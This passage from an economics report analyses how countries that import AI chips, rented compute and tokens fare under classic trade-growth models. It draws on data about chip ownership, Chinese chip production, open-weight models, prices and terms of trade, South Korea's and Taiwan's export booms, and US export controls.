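Volatility has no role in Findlay's model, although the equation g_S = σρθ suggests one. When the terms of trade θ fluctuate, so does the number of machines a country can buy. If the ups and downs were equally large, they would cancel out over time. In the historical evidence they did not, perhaps because owners who cannot predict their export income hesitate to invest. An AI importer with long cloud contracts might face a similar problem, since it owes the same bill in a bad export year as in a good one. But Blattman and colleagues used one import price index for all 35 countries, and machinery made up only 15 per cent of it. The differences between countries in their data come from export prices alone, so their results don't show what happens when the price of imported equipment jumps.

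### What carries over to a new input

Acemoglu and Ventura's estimate applies best to imported AI compute because it describes how the world responds to a country's exports, whatever the country imports. If AI let an importer accumulate capital faster and grow one percentage point a year faster for twenty years while selling the same goods, its terms of trade would fall by 0.6 points a year and end up about 11 per cent lower. However, the estimate is based on trade between 1965 and 1985, and it doesn't cover the case where many importers expand the same exports at once.

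None of these studies can be used to estimate how hard AI is to replace. An importer in 1970 could buy a lathe or a tractor from firms in several countries, or make do with an older one. The historical data therefore average over many machines that had substitutes, and they include no input comparable in importance to AI that only a handful of firms could make.

Relationships from earlier decades may not persist. Kremer and colleagues re-examined the variables that economists in the 1990s had used to predict growth. In 1985, a score one standard deviation higher on an index of political rights predicted 0.6 percentage points more growth a year over the next decade. By 2005 that advantage had almost disappeared, and most other measures of policy and institutions had lost predictive power too. Investment, schooling and population growth, the variables closest to Solow's theory, still predicted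 growth about as well as before. This gives some reason to trust a forecast based on how much AI equipment a country installs more than one based on its AI strategy or regulations.

New data will help only slowly. Growth studies usually compare periods of ten years or more, and AI spending took off only after 2022, so the first full decade will end in the early 2030s. Even then the effect may be hard to see, because growth varies widely between countries. Decade growth rates in Blattman and colleagues' sample had a standard deviation of about 1.7 points. With that much variation, average growth in forty countries that import a lot of AI and forty that import little would typically differ by nearly 0.4 points by chance alone. If AI had raised growth by 0.3 points a year, a large effect for one technology, cross-country statistics could easily miss it.

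## Counts of chips, data centres and models: who can make AI inputs

Growth statistics will take years to show whether AI ties importers' growth to the leaders', but we can already check one assumption behind that link, which is that the South in Findlay's model makes no machines. If today's importers make chips or models that compete with the leaders' products, the assumption fails for them, and their terms of trade can fall only until the domestic version is cheaper than the import.

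### Where the chips stand, who owns them and who makes them

In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu studied which countries control the compute they depend on. For nine cloud companies with about 70 per cent of the world market, they looked at how much AI compute is in each country and at the nationalities of the data centres' owners and the chips' makers. According to ITPro's summary of the study, *So much for data sovereignty*, a handful of cloud companies built the data centres, which are in a few regions and nearly all run on one company's chips.

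Global estimates come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. It measures compute in H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia chip that was most common in 2023 and 2024. A Google TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so it counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* describes the measure as an imperfect proxy because it relies on chips' paper specifications.

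Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72 per cent of the AI compute delivered since 2022 has ended up in the United States. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 63 per cent of the world's AI compute in early 2024 and 71 per cent at the end of 2025. Google alone owns about a quarter. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* attributes over 66 per cent of the capacity in use to Nvidia. Huawei made about 6 per cent of the chips in 2025, and American companies designed nearly all the others.

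| Share of AI chips | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| By location (compute delivered since 2022) | 72% | about 10% | about 18% |
| By owner (compute, end of 2025) | at least 71% | just over 5% | at most 24% |
| By designer (number of chips from the five largest designers, 2025) | about 94% | about 6% | none |

China's share of the world's AI compute is about twice as large by location as by owner, and smuggling may explain much of the difference. The ownership estimate leaves out smuggled chips, which Epoch AI puts at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Google owns a quarter of the world's compute, or about 5 million H100-equivalents, so the total is about 20 million. Including the median estimate of smuggled chips would add roughly 3 percentage points to China's 5% share by owner. Neither share includes the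 chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

A small country that hosts foreign data centres can have a very different share of AI chips depending on whether they are counted by location, owner or designer. Suppose Microsoft runs a data centre in Saudi Arabia that uses its own Nvidia chips. The chips are Saudi by location but American by owner and designer. If the Saudi state company Humain bought and ran the same chips, they would be Saudi by owner too, but still American by designer. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* credits chips to the company that owns them, wherever they are located, and notes that the big American cloud companies often build abroad. Counting by location can therefore make a host country look less dependent on foreign companies than it is.

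In Findlay's model, ownership determines who gets the profits, as in the earlier example of Northern owners of Southern machines, but complete specialisation depends on who makes the machines. By that standard, nearly every country outside the United States and China has no AI chips of its own design in Epoch AI's figures. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost all the American designs, as Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also finds.

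The best-known map of AI compute is based only on location. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024), in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, listed where six large American and Chinese cloud companies had data centres and checked which AI chips customers could rent there. They called countries with chips suited to training models the "Compute North", countries whose chips were better suited to running finished models the "Compute South", and countries with no AI chips to rent "Compute Deserts".

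*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that only 39 countries hosted any of these companies' cloud regions (groups of data centres), and that 30 of those countries had regions with AI chips. The United States and China had 49 regions with AI chips and the rest of the world had 52. This split looks far more even than Epoch AI's estimate because the census counts a region with a few hundred chips the same as one with a hundred thousand. The census also leaves out local cloud companies.

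A country can belong to the Compute North and to the South in Findlay's model if it hosts the newest training chips in a foreign company's data centre but makes nothing that competes with them.

### China as the exception

China is among the leading makers of AI inputs, but it also buys foreign chips and parts, so it is the best available example of a buyer that has become a maker.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 of its Ascend chips in 2025 and will produce 1.5 million in 2026, against 4.5 million and 5.9 million for Nvidia. Huawei's output for 2026 is a quarter of Nvidia's in units but less than 4 per cent in compute (880,000 H100-equivalents against 23 million), because each Nvidia chip does about seven times as much arithmetic as a Huawei chip. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* reports 1.65 million AI chips from all Chinese makers,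 about twice Epoch AI's 2025 figure for Huawei alone.

The data centres differ in the same way. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, 81,000 H100-equivalents, and about 104,000 once another building opens, probably in late December. Epoch AI gives 1,475,000 to Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Horinger therefore has 5.5 per cent of Colossus 2's compute without the extra building and 7 per cent with it, which matches the share Epoch AI published in November 2026.

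Horinger looks larger when measured by electricity than by compute. Its computers draw 170 megawatts, 14 per cent of the 1,246 drawn at Colossus 2, but provide less than 7 per cent as much compute, because its chips need about two and a half times as much electricity for the same computation. Companies and governments usually announce data centres in megawatts or gigawatts, which makes sites with older or weaker chips seem to have more compute than they do.

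Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a larger site than Horinger, also in Inner Mongolia and also using Huawei chips, with 123,000 H100-equivalents, and projects 388,000 by the third quarter of 2027. The city of Ulanqab had attracted 84 data-centre projects worth a total of more than 500 billion yuan ($74 billion) by the end of 2025, according to Caixin Global's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026).

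DeepSeek, which makes some of the best-known open-weight models, is one of the companies building there. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* describes a site of about one gigawatt that could start partial operations in late 2027 or early 2028. The reports come from people familiar with the project, not from DeepSeek. The company already uses Huawei chips for paying customers. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* reports that DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Huawei's Ascend 950 handled substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model.

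It is easier to run a model on Chinese chips than to train one on them. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* attributes this partly to unstable, poorly documented software, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train some. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, and Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether this is technically plausible.

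These chips rely partly on foreign parts. The most important is high-bandwidth memory, a fast type that sits beside the processor and is made mostly by Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. Epoch AI estimates that of Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026, 510,000 will use foreign high-bandwidth memory from stockpiles or smugglers, only 240,000 will use Chinese high-bandwidth memory, and 750,000 will use a slower type. A teardown of Huawei's leading chip of 2025 also found processors made by TSMC. If Huawei could use only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output might stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

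China's production of its own chips limits how far its terms of trade can fall. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for Huawei's Ascend 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices the B300 does 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar, so a Chinese company free to buy either would choose the B300 until its price had more than tripled, or until China's exports bought about 70 per cent fewer of them. For tasks limited by memory speed, which include much of the work of running a model, the two chips offer the same value for money. China's own chips therefore put a fairly high floor under its terms of trade for running models and a much lower one for training them. Huawei's weaker software would lower both floors.

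Chinese companies cannot freely choose which chips to buy, because US export controls keep out Nvidia's most capable chips and the Chinese government pushes data centres towards domestic ones. China's output therefore shows what a very large country can make when it has to, but it is poor evidence that a smaller importer would start making chips merely because they became expensive.

Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. Tom's Hardware puts the Chinese lag at five to ten years. Even the shorter estimate implies a long wait for China, which has its own chip factories, a large home market and strong state support.

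### Models and the open-weight lag

Countries that import AI chips make more models than chips. *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG, uses Epoch AI's data to count notable new language models by country: 104 from the United States, 62 from China, 9 from South Korea, 6 from Europe and 2 from Britain. South Korea is third, although Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, found no major AI chip cluster publicly known to be operating there. A country can evidently develop models with rented chips or small clusters.

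But the number of models is a poor measure of their quality, and the importers have almost no presence at the frontier. Dror Poleg, a writer on technology and economics, added up the estimated training compute of the frontier models in Epoch AI's database and found that the United States and China accounted for nearly all of it. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) places Mistral in France and G42 in the United Arab Emirates in a second rank behind the American and Chinese companies.

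Importers can use good open-weight models without training their own. The best of these are Chinese, and they trail the best closed models by some months. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, led the open-weight models on the index run by Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, as of 3 December 2026. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, twelve days after it launched the model.

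Krugman's transfer rate t is the inverse of the average wait before a technology spreads. If open-weight models are six months behind, their rate is 2 a year. Huawei's chips are three to four years behind, which gives a rate of about 0.29 a year. On these figures, models spread about seven times as fast as chips, even though Huawei is the most successful copier of chips. For nearly every other importer, the transfer rate for chips is close to zero.

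The South in Krugman's model learns to make the good itself, whereas a country that downloads an AI model gains only part of that ability. A Kenyan company with the weights and enough chips can run the model, sell its answers and adapt it to Swahili, but it can't train the next one. It has to wait for Moonshot, DeepSeek or another company to release a better model, and those companies can stop publishing weights whenever they like. The fast transfer rate therefore depends on the decisions of a few Chinese firms rather than on what the importer has learned.

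The importer also needs hardware, and larger models need more of it. At four bits per parameter, a common way of compressing a model, 20 billion parameters take up 10 gigabytes and fit on a good laptop. A trillion parameters take up 500 gigabytes. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of memory, so two would be just enough to hold a model of that size, and a firm with many simultaneous users would need more. At $40,000 each, the chips in an eight-chip server would cost $320,000. Gomes points out that organisations without AI chips can run smaller versions on ordinary servers, though these are usually less capable.

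Gomes argues that cheap access doesn't remove a country's dependence. A country that gets its AI through foreign companies' services depends on those platforms instead of on hardware, and running somebody else's model doesn't give it the ability to train its own. He also notes that prices have fallen most steeply for running existing models, while the infrastructure for advanced training is becoming more concentrated.

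### What other importers have built

In India, Yotta Data Services has more than 16,000 Nvidia H100s, which provide over half the compute behind the government's programme for Indian-made models. They amount to about 1 per cent of the compute in Colossus 2. Bhashini, the national translation service, moved from foreign cloud companies to Yotta in February 2026, and its performance improved by about 40 per cent, Computer Weekly reported. Cassava Technologies, founded by a Zimbabwean entrepreneur, is installing 12,000 Nvidia chips across South Africa, Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria.

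The Gulf states plan to build on a larger scale. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* lists an announced 5 gigawatts in the United Arab Emirates, about four times the power of Colossus 2, and gigawatt-scale projects announced in Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil. The Saudi company Humain aims for 1.9 gigawatts by 2030 and 6.6 by 2034, according to Power Shift Chronicles' *Nowhere to Hide*, which also describes a $10 billion partnership between the Saudi sovereign wealth fund and Google Cloud. Companies have not yet built most of this capacity.

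Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together seem to have less compute than one American site, Amazon's in New Carlisle, Indiana. Gigawatt-scale projects in France and Australia will at best match what the leaders built years earlier. Late builders fall behind easily because the industry is growing so fast. The AI computing capacity that chip companies add each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. If that continued, the quarterly additions would be sixteen times as large in three years, so a country that spent those years building a site of today's leading size would open it when the world had far more AI computing capacity.

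All these programmes run mainly on imported chips, so they change who owns the machines but not who makes them. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* surveyed the "sovereign AI" packages that Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI sell to governments, and found that many change the form of a country's dependence without reducing it. Phillips-Robins and colleagues write that computing equipment makes up the large majority of a data centre's capital cost and sells at similar prices everywhere. A country can supply the land, the building and the power, but most of the money still goes on imports.

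### What they can afford

By Epoch AI's estimates, the site near Ulanqab costs $8.4 billion for 221 megawatts, or about $38 billion per gigawatt. A gigawatt at that price would cost more than a quarter of what Kenya produces in a year. Cassava's 12,000 chips would cost about $400 million at the H100's release price of $34,000 each. A private company could afford that, but the chips would provide less than 1 per cent of Colossus 2's compute.

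Grigorian (2026) argues in *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* that developing countries already have too much public debt to afford costly AI industrial policies. Writing for the Center for Global Development, a research institute in Washington, he adds that governments often measure the full budgetary cost of these policies poorly. He recommends that developing countries focus instead on adopting AI, by improving governance and creating conditions in which businesses can use it productively. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also finds that rapid adoption can matter more than sovereignty for countries behind the technological frontier.

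Europe 2031 makes the main counterargument, that foreign governments and companies will hesitate to cut off a continent that owns a meaningful share of the world's compute. This may be a good reason for the European Union to build compute. The argument is much weaker for a country that can afford only 10,000 chips, because its share would be too small to deter anyone and it would still need its suppliers for replacements.

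Governments can also attract private data centres by helping them open sooner. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the finances of an illustrative 100-megawatt data centre in the United States and found that a one-year delay would cost it more than $500 million over its lifetime, more than a doubling of electricity prices would. Their ranking puts the United States and the United Arab Emirates at the top largely because projects move fastest there, and India would rise from fifth place to second if its projects opened a year sooner. Faster permits and grid connections probably cost governments less than subsidies, which have to be very large to make a difference. However, foreign companies would often own these data centres, so the country would gain compute on its territory and perhaps some tax revenue, but not the profits.

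### Which layers are specialised

Specialisation is close to complete for the physical inputs and much weaker for the models:

| Layer | Leading makers | Competing production elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that print the finest circuits | ASML (Netherlands) | None |
| Fabrication of advanced AI chips | TSMC (mostly in Taiwan) | China, with about half the transistor density |
| High-bandwidth memory | Samsung and SK Hynix (South Korea), Micron (US) | China, in small quantities |
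| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD (all US) | China, three to four years behind |
| Frontier models | US and Chinese companies | A second rank in France and the UAE |
| Running open-weight models | Any country with suitable chips | Widespread |

South Korea doesn't fit either of Findlay's regions. It has no major publicly known AI data centre and buys much of its AI from abroad, but two of its companies make memory that Nvidia needs to ship its chips. The Netherlands is in a similar position with ASML. Both countries import AI as a service and export something essential to it, which the one-price, two-good model can't represent.

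Findlay's assumption holds for chips in most other importing countries, even those that make their own models. A firm that switches from paying for tokens to running an open-weight model on its own servers moves closer to Findlay's South, because it has to replace its imported chips as they wear out or become obsolete.

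## Price and trade data: what AI inputs cost and who earns from them

Most importing countries will keep buying chips, renting them or paying for tokens. In Findlay's model, their growth depends on how much of these their exports can buy. Whether that amount has risen or fallen since 2024 depends on which price we use, because some AI prices have fallen steeply and others have risen.

### Cheaper answers, dearer chips

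The clearest fall is in the cost of work that AI could already do. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tracked the cost of reaching a given score on tests of graduate-level science, competition mathematics and software repair. They multiplied the tokens each model used on a test by the lowest price any provider listed. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. The science result is based on 138 prices for 93 models, but the software result is based on only 21 prices. These rates are for the models that offered the best value when they came out, and across all models the cost fell a little over half as fast.

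Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, estimates that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026. Prices fell much more slowly within market segments, halving every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range models. But an economy model of 2026 is far better than one of 2023, so a firm that needs only 2023 quality has probably seen its costs fall faster than these segment rates.

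Using the best model available has become more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running it on their tests rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year, because the best models are larger and generate many more tokens as they reason. In 2026, the price per token also rose. According to *AI API prices are rising*, a set of online notes, OpenAI charged roughly twice as much for GPT-5.5 as for GPT-5.4, released six weeks earlier. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash cost five times as much per input token as Gemini 2.5 Flash. Tunguz (2026), in *The Unsustainable Subsidy*, suggests that OpenAI had been subsidising its flagship model before the price rose again. If so, OpenAI's investors paid for part of the earlier price fall, and importers couldn't have counted on it for long.

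Chip rents have risen too. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracks the prices that 75 providers post for 17 kinds of chip. The median rate for the newest group rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. Part of that increase comes from a change in the mix, since most of the chips in the group went on sale after October 2024. Contracts for a single, older chip give a cleaner comparison. The Technology Express' *Nvidia H100 Prices Surge as AI Demand Outpaces Supply* reports that the hourly rate for a one-year H100 rental rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributes the rise to a rush of demand from companies such as Anthropic, whose annualised revenue grew from $9 billion to more than $25 billion in one quarter.

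| What the buyer pays for | Period | Change in price |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a fixed test score | April 2024 – Nov 2025 | down 80–90% a year |
| Running the best model of the day on the same test | April 2024 – Nov 2025 | up 3- to 18-fold a year |
| An hour on the newest chips | Oct 2024 – Nov 2026 | from $2.12 to $5.45 |
| An hour on chips from 2020–23 | Oct 2024 – Nov 2026 | from $1.35 to $1.60 |
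| An hour on older chips | Oct 2024 – Nov 2026 | from $1.77 to $1.06 |
| A given amount of computing capacity, bought as chips | since 2023 | down about a third a year |

These prices can diverge because the cost of a job is the number of tokens it takes times the price per token. At $10 per million tokens, a 500-token answer to a short question costs half a cent, and a software repair that takes a newer model 500,000 tokens costs $5. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that the cost of a fixed capability falls fast, but many of the tasks that models have newly learned to do need long outputs, which the customer pays for every time.

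A chip's rent depends on its most valuable use. Suppose an H100 produces $3 worth of tokens an hour. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that each year better algorithms triple the work a chip can do, so a year later it produces three times as many tokens of the same quality. If those tokens sell for a fifth of the old price, the chip earns $1.80 an hour. But its owner can run a newer model instead and earn perhaps $4 an hour by selling fewer tokens at a much higher price. Software progress can therefore raise the rent on a chip even as it makes old tasks cheaper.

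### Which price matches Findlay's machine

In Findlay's model, the South buys machines outright, so the closest AI equivalent is the purchase price of computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49 per cent more performance each year since 2023, after inflation. Performance per dollar barely moved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Big American companies do most of this spending, and a university in Nairobi may well pay more per chip.

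In the cheaper-AI extension, the computing capacity that a unit of the Northern good buys grew by 3 per cent a year. Chips have improved far faster, but they are only part of what a country invests in. If they made up 7.5 per cent of investment and the elasticity of substitution were 1, a 49 per cent annual improvement in chips would make capital as a whole about 3 per cent cheaper each year.

Hourly rents and prices per token both enter the bill b in the rented-AI extension. The right token price depends on the firm's rivals. A bank that uses AI to sort its post can stay with last year's quality and keep the whole saving as the price of that quality falls. A software firm whose competitors use the best model has to pay for that model too, and its b has probably been rising.

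### What importers pay

Importers' total spending on AI is much harder to establish than prices, because standard trade statistics have no separate category for AI. Imported chips count as goods, in the same customs categories as ordinary servers and computer parts. Compute rented from a data centre abroad and tokens bought from a foreign company count as computer services, as do software support and outsourced programming. When a German firm buys tokens from the Irish subsidiary of an American company, the statistics record an import from Ireland.

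Rent paid to a foreign company's local data centre isn't an import, because buyer and seller are in the same country. Suppose an American cloud company builds a $400 million data centre in Kenya and spends $300 million of that on imported equipment. Kenya's goods imports rise by $300 million and foreign investment by $400 million. Kenyan customers then pay the subsidiary $150 million a year. If $50 million of this is profit, Kenya's accounts record $50 million of income going to foreign owners, but they don't record the customers' $150 million as an import. Services imports therefore include none of Kenya's spending on this AI, and goods imports rise once when the data centre is built and not again until the equipment is replaced.

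Company surveys avoid this problem, but firms that know their total cloud bill seldom know how much of it was for AI or how much went abroad. For these reasons, official figures do not give comparable AI import bills for Europe, India, Latin America and Africa.

Renting 12,000 H100s for a year, as many chips as Cassava is installing in Africa, would have cost about $179 million at the October 2025 contract rate and about $247 million at the March 2026 rate. A company that owns its chips avoids such increases until it has to replace them.

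Prices of imported equipment in general have been steadier. South Korea's import prices for capital goods fell by 1.8 per cent in October 2026, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's import prices turn lower in October on cheaper oil* (2026). The dollar lost 1.6 per cent against the won that month, so in dollars these goods cost nearly the same as in September. The category covers all kinds of machinery, though, and one month is weak evidence of a trend.

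### South Korea and Taiwan

South Korea makes much of the memory that goes into AI chips. Its export volume in October 2026 was 43.9 per cent higher than a year earlier, the fastest growth on record, according to central bank data reported in Xinhua's *S. Korea's export volume surges at record pace in October* (2026). Part of the growth came from the month having two more working days than October 2025, according to EconoTimes' *South Korea's October Exports Rise 93.7% as Chip Shipments Surge* (2026). Per working day, the growth was about 31 per cent.

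A Southern country that expanded its exports this fast in Findlay's model would have to accept lower prices. South Korea got higher ones. The Bank of Korea's figures, which 홍 (2026), in *10월 수출물가 상승 전환⋯환율·유가 하락에 수입물가 ↓*, reports in more detail, compare October 2026 with October 2025:

| South Korea | Change over a year |
|---|---|
| Export volume | +43.9% |
| Import volume | +14.9% |
| Export prices, in the currency of the contract | +45.5% |
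| Import prices, in the currency of the contract | +20.5% |
| Terms of trade | +21.3% |
| Income terms of trade | +74.6% |

The income terms of trade, which are the terms of trade multiplied by the volume of exports, measure how much a country could import if it spent all its export earnings. South Korea's rose by three-quarters in a year. Its imports grew by only 14.9 per cent in volume, and it is saving much of the rest of the money abroad, whereas Findlay's South would have spent it on machines. A country's current-account surplus is roughly what it earns abroad minus what it spends there. Lee (2026), in *Korea narrows current account surplus gap with Taiwan amid chip boom*, reports that foreign banks expect this surplus to reach about 16 per cent of output in South Korea and 20.6 per cent in Taiwan in 2026.

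Acemoglu and Ventura's formula accounts for the higher prices through its technology term. Findlay's model can also account for them, since the price of coffee jumps for a while if Northerners suddenly start spending more of their income on it. South Korea in 2026 looks like the first year or two of such a jump, with memory chips in place of coffee.

South Korea's growth rate barely reflects this windfall, because real output counts what a country produces and leaves out the gain from selling it at better prices. The International Monetary Fund forecasts growth of 3.3 per cent for 2026 (Jun 2026, *IMF raises Korea's growth forecast to 3.3%*). If exports are worth 40 per cent of output, a 21 per cent improvement in the terms of trade adds about 8 per cent to what the country can buy. Jun reports that the recovery has not broadly reached households, and the Korea Development Institute, a state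 research institute, expects consumption to pick up only modestly because the extra income is concentrated in the chip industry.

Taiwan's economy, by contrast, grew by 8.76 per cent in 2025 (trend.at, *Taiwans Wirtschaft wächst durch KI-Boom um 13,28%*, 2026). In November 2026, the government's statistics office raised its growth forecast for the year from 11.05 to 13.28 per cent, which would be the fastest since 1978, and forecast 6.51 per cent for 2027 (EconoTimes, *Taiwan Raises 2026 Real GDP Forecast to 13.28% on AI Demand*, 2026). Technology makes up as much as 60 per cent of Taiwan's goods exports, compared with nearly a quarter for the Asia-Pacific region (S&P Global, 2026).

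Taiwanese officials say that consumption and private investment are booming along with exports, but the Taiwan Institute of Economic Research finds the gains concentrated among AI suppliers, according to EconoTimes' *TIER Raises Taiwan's 2026 GDP Estimate to 12.34% on AI Demand* (2026). Hsu's *AI and industrial sector gap widens* (2026) reports that Taiwan Ratings, S&P's Taiwanese subsidiary, sees a widening gap between technology firms and steel and petrochemical producers, which are struggling with Chinese overcapacity and trade barriers.

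In the rest of Asia, too, forecasters expect the AI boom to benefit mainly the economies that make or trade hardware. In September 2026, S&P forecast Asia-Pacific growth of 4.6 per cent in 2026 and 4.4 per cent in 2027, as Sina Finance's *标普：AI相关投资将推动亚太地区科技出口增长* (2026) reports. That month, the Asian Development Bank raised its 2026 forecast for Singapore from 3.2 to 5.0 per cent and for Hong Kong from 3.0 to 4.2, but left Japan at 0.7 and Australia at 2.0, according to 김's *ADB, 韓 3.2%·대만 11%로 상향…같은 반도체 훈풍에도 벌어진 격차* (2026). Moody's Analytics likewise found that the boom favours the Southeast Asian economies most closely tied into the technology supply chain, according to Xinhua's *Southeast Asia growth resilient as AI boom offsets risks* (2026). These forecasts are a poor guide to what Australia will eventually gain, because selling parts for AI brings in income at once, whereas using AI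 may take years to raise output.

Oil exporters have also had a windfall. Dubai crude averaged $110.73 a barrel in October 2026, up some 70 per cent from about $65 a year earlier, more because of war in the Middle East than because of AI. The increase also reduces South Korea's gain, since the country imports its oil. A country that imports both oil and AI and exports neither oil nor chips will have seen its terms of trade worsen in 2026, but mostly because of oil. The overall terms of trade are therefore a poor guide to changes in the price of AI.

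### How much AI an export buys

A better test is to fix the AI service and count the exports needed to pay for it. In this example, one country sells call-centre work at $10 an hour in both 2024 and 2026, and another exports oil at the market price, about $75 a barrel in October 2024 and $110.73 in October 2026. Each buys four things: an AI task that cost $10,000 in 2024, computing capacity that cost $10,000 to buy as chips in 2024, a year's rental of a chip from the 2020–23 generation, and a year's rental of one of the newest chips. For the task, the calculation uses the slower rate of price decline that Gundlach and colleagues found, a factor of 5 a year, and assumes that it has continued since their data ended in November 2025.

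| What the exports pay for | Call-centre hours, 2024 | Call-centre hours, 2026 | Barrels of oil, 2024 | Barrels of oil, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same AI task | 1,000 | 40 | 133 | 4 |
| The same computing capacity, bought | 1,000 | 450 | 133 | 41 |
| A 2020–23 chip, rented for a year | 1,183 | 1,402 | 158 | 127 |
| One of the newest chips, rented for a year | 1,857 | 4,774 | 248 | 431 |

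For a country buying the same task from AI, the terms of trade have improved 25-fold, even though the price of its own export has not changed. Buying chips has also become better value, but renting them has not. A country that exports call-centre work now needs about a fifth more hours of that work to rent the same older chip, and over two and a half times as many to rent one of the newest, though the newest chip of 2026 does much more computing than the newest of 2024.

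The price of a fixed AI task has fallen for two years, which is evidence against the worry that AI importers face ever worse terms of trade. The evidence is weaker for firms that have to keep up with the best model. It also depends on the call-centre country still being able to charge $10 an hour, which it could not do if cheap AI did the same work. The oil exporter doesn't face that risk.

### A boom or a steady state

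Forecasters have found even one year of this boom hard to predict. In December 2025, Taiwan Ratings expected Taiwan's growth to slow to 2.4 per cent in 2026 as investment in AI shrank (Focus Taiwan, *Taiwan's economic growth to slow to 2.4% in 2026*, 2025). By July it had raised its forecast to 6.3 per cent and then to 8.2 per cent (CNA, *中華信評上調台灣今年GDP成長率預估值至8.2% 提醒企業7大風險*, 2026). The government's figure in November was more than five times Taiwan Ratings' original forecast.

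Getting halfway to a steady state takes 23 years in the coffee example and about 63 years in Acemoglu and Ventura's estimate for real countries. So two or three years of terms-of-trade data can show which way prices are moving, but not where they will settle.

The suppliers' earnings are particularly hard to project, because they depend on how fast their customers are expanding. If cloud companies own 100 chips, replace 20 of them each year and want to own 50 per cent more by the end of the year, they buy 70. The next year they have 150 chips, replace 30 and want to grow by only 10 per cent, so they buy 45. Their stock is still growing, but the chipmakers' sales have fallen by more than a third. Memory chip prices would probably fall as well, which would worsen South Korea's terms of trade.

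The Asean+3 Macroeconomic Research Office, which monitors the region's economies, calls AI demand a two-sided risk for Asia, according to Morningstar's *Asia's Growth Vulnerable to AI-Related Demand, Amro Says* (2026). A slump in AI investment would hurt exporters such as Taiwan and South Korea, but it would make chips cheaper to rent in importing countries such as Kenya while it lasted.

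## Laws, export controls and supply cut-offs: does dependence run one way?

Findlay's model has no government, and importers can always find a seller. Real governments sometimes bar their companies from selling, and if an importer cannot find another seller, the price does not matter. The model has no variable for that risk.

The model's equations can still give an idea of the loss from a cut-off. Suppose all trade stops for a year in the coffee example's steady state, where the South has 200 machines for every 100 units of Northern output. The South adds no machines that year, while the North grows by 3 per cent. When trade resumes, the South grows a little faster than the North and regains half the lost ground in 23 years. The loss is small because the South's existing machines keep running during the cut-off.

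A country that rents AI is more exposed to a supply cut-off than one that imports machines. In the rented-AI extension, every machine needs an AI service to run, so an interruption of 19 days (the length of a real one in June 2026) would stop production for 19 days and reduce the year's output by 5 per cent. The same 19 days without deliveries of new machines would leave the South with only 0.16 per cent fewer machines. A country that owns its chips is in between. If a fifth of them wear out or become obsolete each year, it would still have about half after three years without a supplier.

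### American rules on chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In January 2025, the Biden administration extended controls worldwide with the AI Diffusion Rule. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes its three tiers: eighteen close allies got preferential access, countries under an American arms embargo faced a near-total ban, and everyone else faced caps on the compute they could import. Allies in the capped tier objected, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The rule's main obligations had not yet taken effect, so nobody can measure how the caps would have affected the middle tier.

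The current rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), a law firm's guide, the rule formally removes most of the Diffusion Rule and requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to five more countries: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. The Commerce Department cites the risk that buyers there will pass the chips on to China.

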